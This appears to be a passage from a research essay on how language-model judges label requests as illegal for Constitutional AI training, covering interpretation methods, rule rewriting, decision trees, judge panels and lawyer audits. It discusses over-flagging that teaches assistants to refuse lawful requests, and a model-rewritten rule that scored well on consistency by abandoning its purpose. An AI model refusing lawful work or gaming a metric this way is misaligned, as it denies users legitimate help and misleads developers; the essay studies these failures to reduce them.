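This is mildly encouraging, but the conversations were a poor test of legal judgement. Most everyday conversations have nothing to do with crime, so any judge model can recognise that the response complies. If 4 percent of the conversations raised a real question of legality and the judges divided three to two on each, the rule's average entropy would still be only 0.04. The rule could therefore rank low even if the judges split as evenly as five judges can on every request whose legality was in question. All four rules also combine illegality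 with other faults, which can hide disagreement about the law.

#### A tendency to read rules broadly

To find out how judge models read rules by default, He and colleagues gave them two instructions. The narrow one was to apply the words exactly as written, and the broad one was to serve the rule's purpose even if that meant departing from the text. Where the two led to opposite verdicts, they checked which verdict the model gave with neither instruction.

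All five models leaned towards the broad reading on average, but this varied by rule. Most models read a rule about being ethical and avoiding toxicity narrowly.

Reading "encouraging illegal activity" broadly could cause over-flagging by covering answers that only explain how a crime works. Criminal courts tend instead to resolve doubts in the accused's favour. But a broad reading doesn't always make a rule stricter. For example, a rule that requires responses to "support" liberty is easier to satisfy if "support" covers more. The experiment therefore suggests one possible cause of over-flagging but doesn't show how much it contributes.

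### Prescribing a method of interpretation

If judge models disagree because they read rules differently, a developer could tell them all to read rules the same way. He et al. tried 12 methods based on ones US courts use. Under "ordinary meaning", the model gives words their everyday sense unless the context calls for a technical one. Under "negative implication", it treats anything a list leaves out as deliberately excluded. Under "surplus meaning", it assumes that every word adds something, and under "harmonization", it reads the parts of a rule so that they don't conflict.

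The researchers tested the methods on the five rules the judges had disagreed on most, using 5,000 conversations. The table shows average entropy, so lower numbers mean more agreement.

| Rule | No method | Ordinary meaning | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise universal equality | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.55 (negative implication) |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.57 (surplus meaning) |
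| Prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.43 (negative implication) |
| Avoid assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.40 (harmonization or broad reading) |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.42 (harmonization) |

Naming a method usually reduced disagreement, but some methods increased it, and no method was best for every rule. The broad reading was among the best methods for the rule on assumptions about the user, but it slightly raised entropy for the rule on human control. Even with the best method, the judges often disagreed.

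Agreement reached this way also depends on which method the developer chooses. Two methods could each make the judges more consistent but lead them to opposite verdicts, and the greater consistency would not show which verdict a lawyer would accept.

### Rewriting the rules

Rewriting the rules reduced disagreement far more. He and colleagues used a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, to rewrite five rules so that Qwen2.5 32B would reach the same verdict under all 12 methods of interpretation. In one version, the small model proposed ten revisions per round and the researchers kept the one with the lowest entropy. In another, they trained the small model by reinforcement learning, with 80 percent of the reward for consistent verdicts and 20 percent for staying close to the original wording.

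The best revisions almost eliminated the disagreement. Entropy fell from 0.337 to 0.016 for a rule about long-term risks to humanity, and from 0.265 to 0.027 for a rule about torture and cruelty. These figures come from one judge model using different methods, so they don't show that different models would agree on the revised rules.

Seven people then checked whether the meaning had changed. Most accepted all five revisions from the model trained on all the rules together, but only one of the five from the untrained version. One rejected revision replaced the rule about long-term risks with a requirement to include an "original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Judges can easily agree on whether a response contains a song, so the new rule scored well on consistency even though it no longer served the original rule's purpose.

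Even the accepted revisions changed what the rules required. The original torture rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the revision forbade them to "promote or condone" it. A soup recipe arguably breaks the original rule but clearly satisfies the revision. Much of the gain in agreement probably came from conversations in which the rule's subject never came up.

The four legality rules would benefit less from this change, because they are already prohibitions. The hard part of applying them is deciding what the law forbids and what counts as encouragement, and a rewrite that removed those decisions could produce a rule that no longer follows the law. For example, a rule against any mention of drugs would be easier to apply consistently than a rule against encouraging illegal drug sales, but it would forbid much lawful conversation. He and colleagues acknowledge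 that their method doesn't guarantee that a revised rule still does what its author intended.

### Which principle wins

A judge model that interprets the law correctly may still produce a label that doesn't reflect it, because other principles compete with legality. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes each preference label as a small act of interpretation, which includes deciding what the user is asking, which principles apply and which takes priority.

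Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call the freedom to make these decisions "alignment discretion" and measure how labellers use it. They asked GPT-4o which response in each pair better followed each of 21 principles, or whether neither did. In two datasets of human preference labels, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, the principles conflicted on 15 to 20 percent of pairs, with some favouring one response and some the other.

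The researchers called a label arbitrary if it went against principles that all favored the same response or were neutral. By this measure, 28.9 percent of the human labels in HH-RLHF were arbitrary, as were 14.4 percent of the general preference labels in PKU-SafeRLHF. Human labels are therefore an imperfect standard for judging AI feedback, although some of the labels counted as arbitrary may reflect good reasons missing from the list of principles.

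Buyl and colleagues also examined what happens when the labels are used in training. They ranked the principles by how often each one prevailed in a conflict, then counted the pairs that two labellers ranked in opposite orders. The figures below compare each model with the human labels in HH-RLHF.

| Model | Share of principle pairs ranked differently |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B preference model | 14% |
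| Llama 3 8B assistant before training | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B assistant after training | 71% |
| Mistral 7B preference model | 21% |
| Mistral 7B assistant before training | 39% |
| Mistral 7B assistant after training | 44% |

The preference models copied the human priorities fairly closely, but the assistants trained with them didn't move any closer to those priorities. If this holds generally, errors in the labels would also affect the assistant less directly than the calculations above suggest. The evidence is limited, because the assistants were small and the researchers measured their priorities by asking them which of two responses was better, not by examining what the assistants wrote. An assistant might learn to refuse certain requests without changing how it judges other models' responses.

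None of the 21 principles mentions illegality. Buyl and colleagues argue that judging a principle such as "don't help with illegal activity" takes less discretion than deciding which response is "safer". That is plausible, because statutes and court decisions limit the possible answers. But it still takes some discretion, and legal experts who read the same Greek statute agreed very little about which tweets could be prosecuted.

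### When disagreement carries information

He et al. and Buyl et al. treat inconsistent judgements mainly as something to reduce. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue that disagreement can be a sign that a rule has several reasonable readings. They call it "ambiguity collapse" when a model picks one of those readings and presents it as the only answer, bypassing the people who would normally debate it.

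The paper distinguishes two sources of doubt. A word is ambiguous if it has several meanings, as "harmful" can refer to physical or emotional harm. It is vague if its meaning is clear but its boundary isn't, as with "tall". A definition can resolve ambiguity but often leaves vagueness. The paper's example is an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT to find library books that depicted "sex acts". The Bible is a borderline case, but a yes-or-no answer wouldn't show that.

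Gur-Arieh and colleagues criticise the attempt to rewrite rules until judge models agree. They argue that if the judges disagree about what benefits humanity, reasonable people would too, and that making the models agree would only create a false consensus.

The argument is stronger for moral principles than for legal ones, because legislatures and courts settle what is illegal, while nobody has the authority to settle what benefits humanity. California's Supreme Court decided who needs consent under section 632.7, so a judge model that follows the overturned decision is wrong. Before that ruling, though, a split between judge models would have reflected a real legal dispute, and a single confident label would have hidden that dispute from the developer and taught the assistant only one side.

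### Do comparisons need less legal accuracy?

A developer might reply that these concerns apply to verdicts, while Constitutional AI uses comparisons. The judge model only has to identify the worse of two responses, so if it overestimates the illegality of both by the same amount, the error cancels out.

For some pairs, a judge model can give the right label despite a mistake about the law. In the earlier phone-call example, one response suggested announcing the recording and the other explained how to hide it. A judge model that wrongly treated one person's consent as enough could still prefer the first response because it sounds less like encouragement.

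A judge model's error about the law doesn't cancel out when one response helps and the other refuses. Suppose a user wants to record an extortionist, and the recording is lawful. Neither response encourages a crime, so the legality principle gives no reason to prefer either. A judge model that classifies the recording as illegal will count that against only the helpful response and favour the refusal. Assistants learn when to refuse from pairs like this.

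The prompt also affects the labels. The 2022 procedure had no neutral option, so even a judge model that understood the law perfectly would have to decide the extortion example on other grounds, such as politeness or length.

Comparisons therefore reduce the number of legal errors that reach the assistant, and the size of the reduction depends on how many pairs contrast help with refusal. Such pairs may have been uncommon in the 2022 procedure, because both responses came from a model that had already learned to give milder answers. The figures from He and colleagues don't show how large the reduction is, because their judge models gave verdicts instead of comparing responses.

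### Does "illegal" mean what lawyers mean by it?

Another reply is that lawyers are the wrong reference. The principles in a constitution aren't statutes, and their writers may have used "illegal" loosely to mean anything most people would consider criminal. The phrase "illegal, unethical or immoral" gives this some support, since it looks more like a general description of bad behaviour than three separate tests.

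Even in everyday speech, "illegal" normally means "against the law". Someone who calls secret recording illegal and then learns that the law allows it would usually admit to a mistake rather than claim to have meant something else. So the law determines whether the everyday word applies, at least where the law is clear. But lawyers have no special authority over what a developer means by words like "encourages" in a principle.

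Telling judge models to use ordinary meanings wouldn't eliminate disagreement either. In He and colleagues' experiment, that instruction still left considerable disagreement on all five rules. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also doubt that a contested word always has one ordinary meaning. They point out that "landscaping" in the trampoline case could mean decorating a garden, maintaining it or reshaping the land.

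A developer who wants the popular sense of "illegal" should compare the judge model with laypeople and state that sense in the principle, for example by writing "conduct that most people would regard as criminal". Lay labels would also be noisy, as the German incitement study showed. If a company tells users that its assistant refuses illegal requests, they will reasonably take "illegal" to mean against the law, so lawyers remain the right reference for checking that claim.

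### Can judge models agree and all be wrong?

Measuring agreement between judge models is much cheaper than measuring their agreement with lawyers, so a developer may want to rely on it instead. How safe this is depends on how independent the models' errors are.

Suppose five judge models each wrongly flag 10 percent of the 960 lawful requests in the original example. If their errors are independent, a majority of the five will wrongly flag about eight requests. If all five make the same errors, the majority will wrongly flag 96. If half of each model's errors are common to all five, the majority will wrongly flag about 49. Adding more models removes the errors specific to each model but leaves the shared ones.

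The evidence suggests that language models make many of the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, in which larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors, even across providers. It also cites Goel and colleagues, who found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. But it also cites work by Verga and colleagues in which panels of smaller judges from different companies reduced bias. *CARE* (2026) notes that many methods for combining labels assume errors are unrelated, although judge models can share a bias toward long or formal answers.

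This seems to hold for legal questions too, since the models that answered the 500 appeals questions agreed with each other much more often than with the courts.

Buyl and colleagues' results contain an extreme case of the same problem. The researchers used GPT-4o to supply the judgements about each principle, then tested it as one of the labellers. Less than 1 percent of its labels went against the principles, compared with 9.3 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3 on HH-RLHF. The researchers point out that GPT-4o did so well because they were comparing it with itself.

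## Raising agreement and deciding which labels to use

A developer whose judge model often disagrees with lawyers can change how the model assigns labels, or train only on the labels that seem trustworthy. Both approaches still need lawyers, because judge models can be consistent and agree with each other but still be wrong about the law.

### Splitting an offence into yes-or-no questions

Rulemapping is a method for drawing a legal rule as a tree of yes-or-no questions. A legal expert writes the questions, a language model answers them one at a time, and ordinary program code works out from the answers whether something is illegal. German courts, law firms and agencies have used an older version, without language models, for more than two decades. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) tests the newer version on incitement to hatred under section 130(1) of the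 German Criminal Code.

The paper's example tree covers the first part of that section and turns its three conditions (conduct, target and public peace) into six questions. Two are about conduct (whether the post incites hatred, and whether it calls for violent or arbitrary measures), three are about the possible kinds of target, and one is about public peace. A post is punishable only if each condition gets at least one "yes". Each question has short notes that the expert drew from court decisions and legal commentaries.

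One post in the dataset calls Germans a subhuman race of "potatoes", a slang insult for ethnic Germans, and says they should be wiped out and replaced. The conduct condition holds because the post calls for violence. The target condition holds because Germans are a national group. They also count as a section of the population, since about a tenth of Germany's residents aren't German. But the public-peace condition fails because, according to the commentary that von Cossel follows, a majority population doesn't face the realistic threat of exclusion that this condition requires. Every condition must hold, so the post isn't punishable under this provision.

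A judge model that reacted to the post's tone would almost certainly flag it. The tree gives a different verdict only because of the notes on public peace. Without them, a model could reasonably answer "yes" to the public peace question. A lawyer who rejects the verdict can see which answer to dispute and can correct the notes without changing the rest of the tree.

### Results for six models

Von Cossel compared Rulemapping with two ordinary prompts. The plain prompt asked whether a post was punishable under section 130(1) without supplying any law. The long prompt supplied the statute, definitions of its terms and an explanation of how the conditions fit together, then told the model to work through them step by step. The six models date from 2024 and 2025.

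| Model | Rulemapping: precision / recall | Long prompt: precision / recall | Plain prompt: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 86% / 89% | 49% / 69% | 35% / 89% |
| GPT-4o | 83% / 84% | 34% / 99% | 37% / 91% |
| o1 | 80% / 82% | 36% / 100% | 34% / 100% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 48% / 91% | 37% / 93% | 28% / 100% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 75% / 50% | 37% / 94% | 34% / 95% |
| GPT-5 mini | 73% / 14% | 29% / 100% | 33% / 97% |

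With three of the models, Rulemapping more than doubled the plain prompt's precision and still found more than 80 percent of the punishable posts. It failed with the other three. DeepSeek V3 still flagged too many posts, GPT-OSS 120B missed half of the punishable ones, and GPT-5 mini missed nearly all of them.

This table shows how well each method reproduces labels from trained laypeople, not lawyers. Two paid annotators labelled the posts for Zufall and colleagues' dataset, and von Cossel used only the 868 posts on which they agreed. The 132 posts on which they disagreed were probably among the hardest, so leaving them out made the test easier.

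A legal expert labelled 102 posts, but only nine of them were illegal. With Rulemapping, GPT-4o found eight of the nine and wrongly flagged five lawful posts, compared with 16 for the plain prompt and 22 for the long one. Mistral Large also found eight and wrongly flagged seven. GPT-5 mini flagged only one post, which was lawful. Finding eight out of nine is consistent with a true recall between about 52 and nearly 100 percent, so the expert labels are much stronger evidence that Rulemapping reduces over-flagging than of how many illegal posts it finds.

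There are other reasons for caution. Von Cossel works for the Rulemapping Group, and the experiments used a proprietary commercial implementation. The tree was also refined once on about 50 other posts, and the paper describes no similar tuning of the two prompts.

Illegal posts were also more common than they would be in ordinary traffic. The published rates imply that about 9 percent of the 868 posts were punishable and that Mistral Large, using the tree, wrongly flagged about 1.4 percent of the lawful ones. If only 0.9 percent of posts were punishable, as in Zufall and colleagues' sample of real abusive tweets, Mistral Large's precision with the tree would fall from 86 to about 36 percent. The plain prompt's precision would fall to about 5 percent.

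#### Why the same tree can help one model and ruin another

Requiring several conditions makes false alarms rarer but misses more common. Suppose a model wrongly answers "yes" to 30 percent of the conditions that a post doesn't meet, and its errors are independent. It will flag 30 percent of the lawful posts that fail one of three conditions, 9 percent of those that fail two, and about 3 percent of those that fail all three.

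To identify a punishable post, however, the model must answer three questions correctly. If it recognises each condition 95 percent of the time, it will find 86 percent of punishable posts. At 90 percent, it will find 73 percent. GPT-5 mini's recall of 14 percent is what a model would get by recognising each condition only about half the time. A developer should therefore measure errors on each question separately, because one overly strict answer is enough to make the model miss a punishable post.

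Von Cossel suggests using a plain prompt to find possible violations and a tree to check them. With the plain prompt, o1 flagged roughly 230 of the 868 posts, including essentially all the punishable ones, so the tree would have been needed for only about a quarter of the posts.

### When more legal context helps

The long prompt contained much the same law as the tree but hardly improved precision for most models. The main difference is that with the long prompt, the model wrote its own conclusion, so it could call a post punishable even after finding that a condition was missing, which Rulemapping's code prevents.

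How much the legal material leaves the model to work out also matters. Ludwig and colleagues found that adding the text of section 130 lowered average agreement with experts, whereas short guidelines more than doubled GPT-4o's recall on void employment clauses. Anyone applying a statute must first turn it into a test, while a good guideline already provides one. Separate questions also did badly in Ludwig and colleagues' study, but those questions covered only part of the offence.

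Some of Rulemapping's apparent benefit may come from how the reference labels were made. The laypeople answered questions about 15 elements of the offence, and a fixed rule turned their answers into a verdict, much as Rulemapping does. This similarity gives Rulemapping an advantage over a prompt that asks for an overall judgement. The six questions had a similar advantage in the German defamation task.

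The best format also depends on the model. In the defamation task, Gnadt and colleagues found that three of their four main models did best with six separate questions, but Gemma-4 26B did better with all six in one prompt (an average macro-F1 of 0.715 against 0.687). GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, rose from 0.440 with only the section titles to 0.716 with separate questions, though the questions may not explain the whole gain because that second prompt also included labelled examples. The choice of model mattered more than the format, with a gap of 0.31 between the best and worst models. A developer should therefore compare several models before paying lawyers to write trees.

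### One tree per offence

A legal researcher with experience of modelling rules but no special knowledge of the offence took about three hours to research and write the tree for section 130(1), then another four to five to refine it. That is little work for a single offence, but a principle against "illegal activity" covers hundreds. At the same pace, 100 offences in one jurisdiction would take about 750 hours, and someone would have to update the trees whenever the law changed.

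The developer also has to match each request to the right tree. With most of the ordinary prompts in von Cossel's study, the model flagged posts denying the Holocaust. This was an error because the task covered only section 130(1) of the German criminal code, and Holocaust denial is punished under section 130(3). Under a principle that covers any crime, flagging such a post could be correct, and a developer who had built a tree only for section 130(1) would wrongly label it lawful.

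Language models could draft the trees, but a lawyer would still have to check them. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026), nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each turned ten provisions of EU law into trees. Software then searched for combinations of facts on which two trees would give opposite verdicts. About half of the 304 pairs with enough in common to compare disagreed on at least one combination.

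Some disagreements reflected a real legal dispute. Four models' trees prohibited a system that sorts people by race for the police based on their faces, and four allowed it, depending on the interpretation of an exception in the EU's AI Act. Other disagreements came from plain mistakes. In a rule on unfair contract terms, for example, Kimi K2.5 required both of two conditions when either was enough.

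Comparing drafts is a good way to find questions for a lawyer, but it can't reveal errors that the drafts share. For example, two models made the same mistake about when a contract term counts as not individually negotiated, so comparing their trees didn't expose it. The models were given only the text of each provision, without the guidance and case law a lawyer would consult, so better-informed drafts might disagree less.

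### A working procedure

These results, together with those on repetition and rewording, suggest a procedure for labelling requests:

1. **Name the conduct and the law.** Replace "Is this illegal?" with a question such as "Would recording this call violate section 632.7 of the California Penal Code?" If users rarely mention a location, choose a default jurisdiction and record that choice with the label.
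2. **Split the question.** Have a lawyer write or approve a yes-or-no question for each condition and exception, and let code combine the answers. The lawyer's approval matters because, as He and colleagues found, rewriting a rule until models agree can change what it requires.
3. **Repeat and reword.** Ask each question several times and in several neutral wordings. Also change a decisive fact in some requests, to check that the label changes when it should.
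4. **Keep the labels that hold.** Send the others to a lawyer or leave them out of training.
5. **Audit the labels that held.** Have lawyers label a sample of them without seeing the judge model's answers.

In the second step, the model should be able to answer "not stated", which von Cossel's yes-or-no questions didn't allow. The table shows, in simplified form, how code could combine the answers about section 632.7.

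| Request | Mobile or cordless phone? | Someone hasn't consented? | Exception applies? | Label under section 632.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile call, friend hasn't agreed, user wants to remember the conversation | Yes | Yes | No | Unlawful |
| Friend has agreed, type of phone unknown | Not stated | No | Not stated | Lawful |
| Mobile call, no consent, user wants evidence of extortion by the other party | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lawful |
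| "How do I record a call without telling the other person?" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Unsettled |

A missing fact matters only if it could change the verdict. In the second row, everyone has consented, so the verdict is the same whatever phones the callers use. The last request is unsettled even if a judge model answers it consistently, and the lawyer can use the "not stated" answers to see what to ask.

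As of December 2026, nobody appears to have tested this whole procedure on requests to AI assistants. The evidence for individual steps comes mostly from other tasks.

### Letting a judge model abstain

The fourth step needs a threshold, such as keeping only labels that appear in 18 of 20 runs. Researchers have developed ways to choose the threshold from items with known answers instead of guessing. An early one, *Trust or Escalate* (2024), uses a judge model's confidence to decide whether to accept its verdict or pass the item to another judge, with a statistical guarantee about how often the accepted verdicts agree with people.

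Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, applied this idea to judging whether answers to factual questions were correct. Adapted to legality labels, the basic method would work like this:

1. Lawyers label a random sample of requests.
2. The judge model labels the same requests and gives each label an uncertainty score, based on its probabilities or on how often its answer changes.
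3. For each possible threshold, the developer counts the labels that would pass and how many of them are wrong.
4. From those two counts, the developer calculates the highest error rate that is still plausible (the Clopper–Pearson upper bound).
5. The developer picks the threshold that accepts the most labels while keeping that bound below a chosen limit.

For an error rate limit of 5 percent and 95 percent confidence, a threshold would qualify if the lawyers found no errors among 59 accepted labels, at most two among 124, or at most five among 208. Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by chance, so Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that corrects for this.

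Their system searches the web for items it is uncertain about and judges them again using the results. With errors limited to 20 percent, Qwen3-14B accepted about 45 percent of the items in one set of trivia questions without a search. Items that remain uncertain after the search are meant to go to human review, but the experiments left them out. For legal questions, a collection of current statutes would be a safer source than the open web, but the employment study suggests that full legal texts might help less than short rules.

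Like raw agreement, the guarantee can mislead when illegal requests are rare, because a model that confidently labels everything lawful could meet a 5 percent limit. Developers should set separate limits for "illegal" and "lawful" labels, and check what share of the illegal requests the accepted labels identify. The guarantee also depends on future requests resembling the sample, so developers need new lawyer labels for a new product or country.

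### Panels of judge models

Another way to choose labels is to accept those that several models agree on. The evidence for this method is weak, including in law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked. The majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of them, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 percent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

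The vote lost partly because of shared mistakes, but also because the panel included models with accuracies below 60 percent. Its result was still about ten points better than the average member's. Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, and conclude that the group has the answers but can't recover them by voting. That figure is weak evidence, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right about 98.7 percent of the time.

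Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel provides. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of r, then:

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. If a developer had accepted the unanimous labels without checking, 9 percent of them would have been wrong.

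Other tests give similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that errors were even more closely related among accurate frontier models. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small models beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points, and debate between models never beat the strongest participant. None of these three studies used legal questions, but the Colombian results suggest that the same is true of legal tasks.

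A panel can help if its members make different mistakes. Steigerwald and colleagues won the German defamation task with nine voters built from two base models trained in different ways and on different sets of tweets. This panel scored 83.0 on the final test, while their first entry, with six less varied voters, scored 78.6. Some of the gain may come from more voters or better models. The winning panel also required thousands of labelled tweets, and the team used about 4,000 hours of computing time to train the candidates for all four of the competition's tasks.

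Hossain and colleagues recommend choosing the voting method on trusted examples before applying it to new data. For a legality principle, those examples would be requests labeled by lawyers. A developer without such labels can still use a panel of models to decide which requests lawyers should read first, starting with those the models disagree on, but a unanimous vote doesn't justify skipping the audit.

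### Auditing the labels that hold

Stable errors pass every test of repetition and rewording, so only lawyers can find them. The number of labels they need to read depends on the precision required. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin m, with 95 percent confidence, the sample size is approximately:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

For an expected error rate of 5 percent and a margin of two percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 456 labels. A margin of one point would take about 1,825. At the pace of Korre and colleagues' experts, one lawyer would need about 32 hours to label 456 items, and having two lawyers label each item would double the total hours.

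If 4 percent of requests were illegal, a simple random sample of 456 would contain about 18 illegal requests, too few to measure recall well. The audit therefore needs the same extra sampling and weighting as the first comparison with lawyers.

The table shows invented results for 10,000 stable labels. The developer has divided the "lawful" labels using a keyword search for crime-related terms, which doesn't depend on the judge model.

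| Group | Labels | Lawyers read | Errors found | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled illegal | 500 | 150 | 60 (40%) | 200 |
| Labelled lawful, matches a crime term | 1,500 | 150 | 15 (10%) | 150 |
| Labelled lawful, no match | 8,000 | 156 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 456 | 75 | 350 (3.5%) |

The lawyers rejected 16 percent of the labels they read, but this overstates the overall error rate because they read so many doubtful labels. After weighting, the estimated error rate is 3.5 percent overall but 40 percent among the "illegal" labels. The judge model also correctly labeled only 300 of an estimated 450 illegal requests, a recall of 67 percent. Recall may be even lower. The lawyers found no errors among the 156 labels they read from the largest group, but that result is consistent with an error rate of up to 1.9 percent there, or about 150 more missed requests.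 An audit should therefore report precision and recall as well as overall error, and further reading should concentrate on the group that adds the most uncertainty to these estimates.

The audit should also report the model's results separately for requests on which the lawyers agreed and those on which they disagreed, so that the disagreements stay visible. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which tested judge models on descriptions of computer code, found that combining human ratings into one label often made the models appear to match or surpass people when the raters disagreed. If the errors cluster in one topic, such as secret recording, the developer should remove or relabel every request on that topic, because correcting only the sampled labels would leave the other errors in the training data.

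### What happens to the hard cases

Leaving out unsettled requests makes the remaining labels more accurate, but it also removes the cases an assistant could learn the most from. An assistant trained only on clear examples would have to guess how to handle borderline ones, and could refuse lawful requests because they resemble obvious crimes.

*Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) keeps the hard cases instead of dropping them. It found that labels from Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, became less accurate as the two responses became harder to compare, so its method trains the preference model on easy pairs first and harder ones later. This doesn't correct the labels on the hard cases, so the assistant would still learn any consistent legal mistake in them.

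People can correct the labels on hard cases. *RLTHF* (2025) trains a reward model on labels from a language model, then uses the pattern of the reward model's scores to find items that the language model probably mislabelled. People correct those items, and the process repeats. The method matched the quality of fully human labelling with much less human work. On legality labels, though, it could miss systematic over-flagging. If the judge model labels every request about secret recording as illegal, the reward model will learn that pattern and the wrong labels won't stand out.

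For many unsettled requests, a lawyer shouldn't have to choose between "lawful" and "unlawful". If the Californian user doesn't mention what the call is about, the lawyer can say that the answer depends on it. The developer can then add a response that explains the consent rule and its exceptions, or asks for the missing fact, and label that response as better than both a flat refusal and unqualified instructions.
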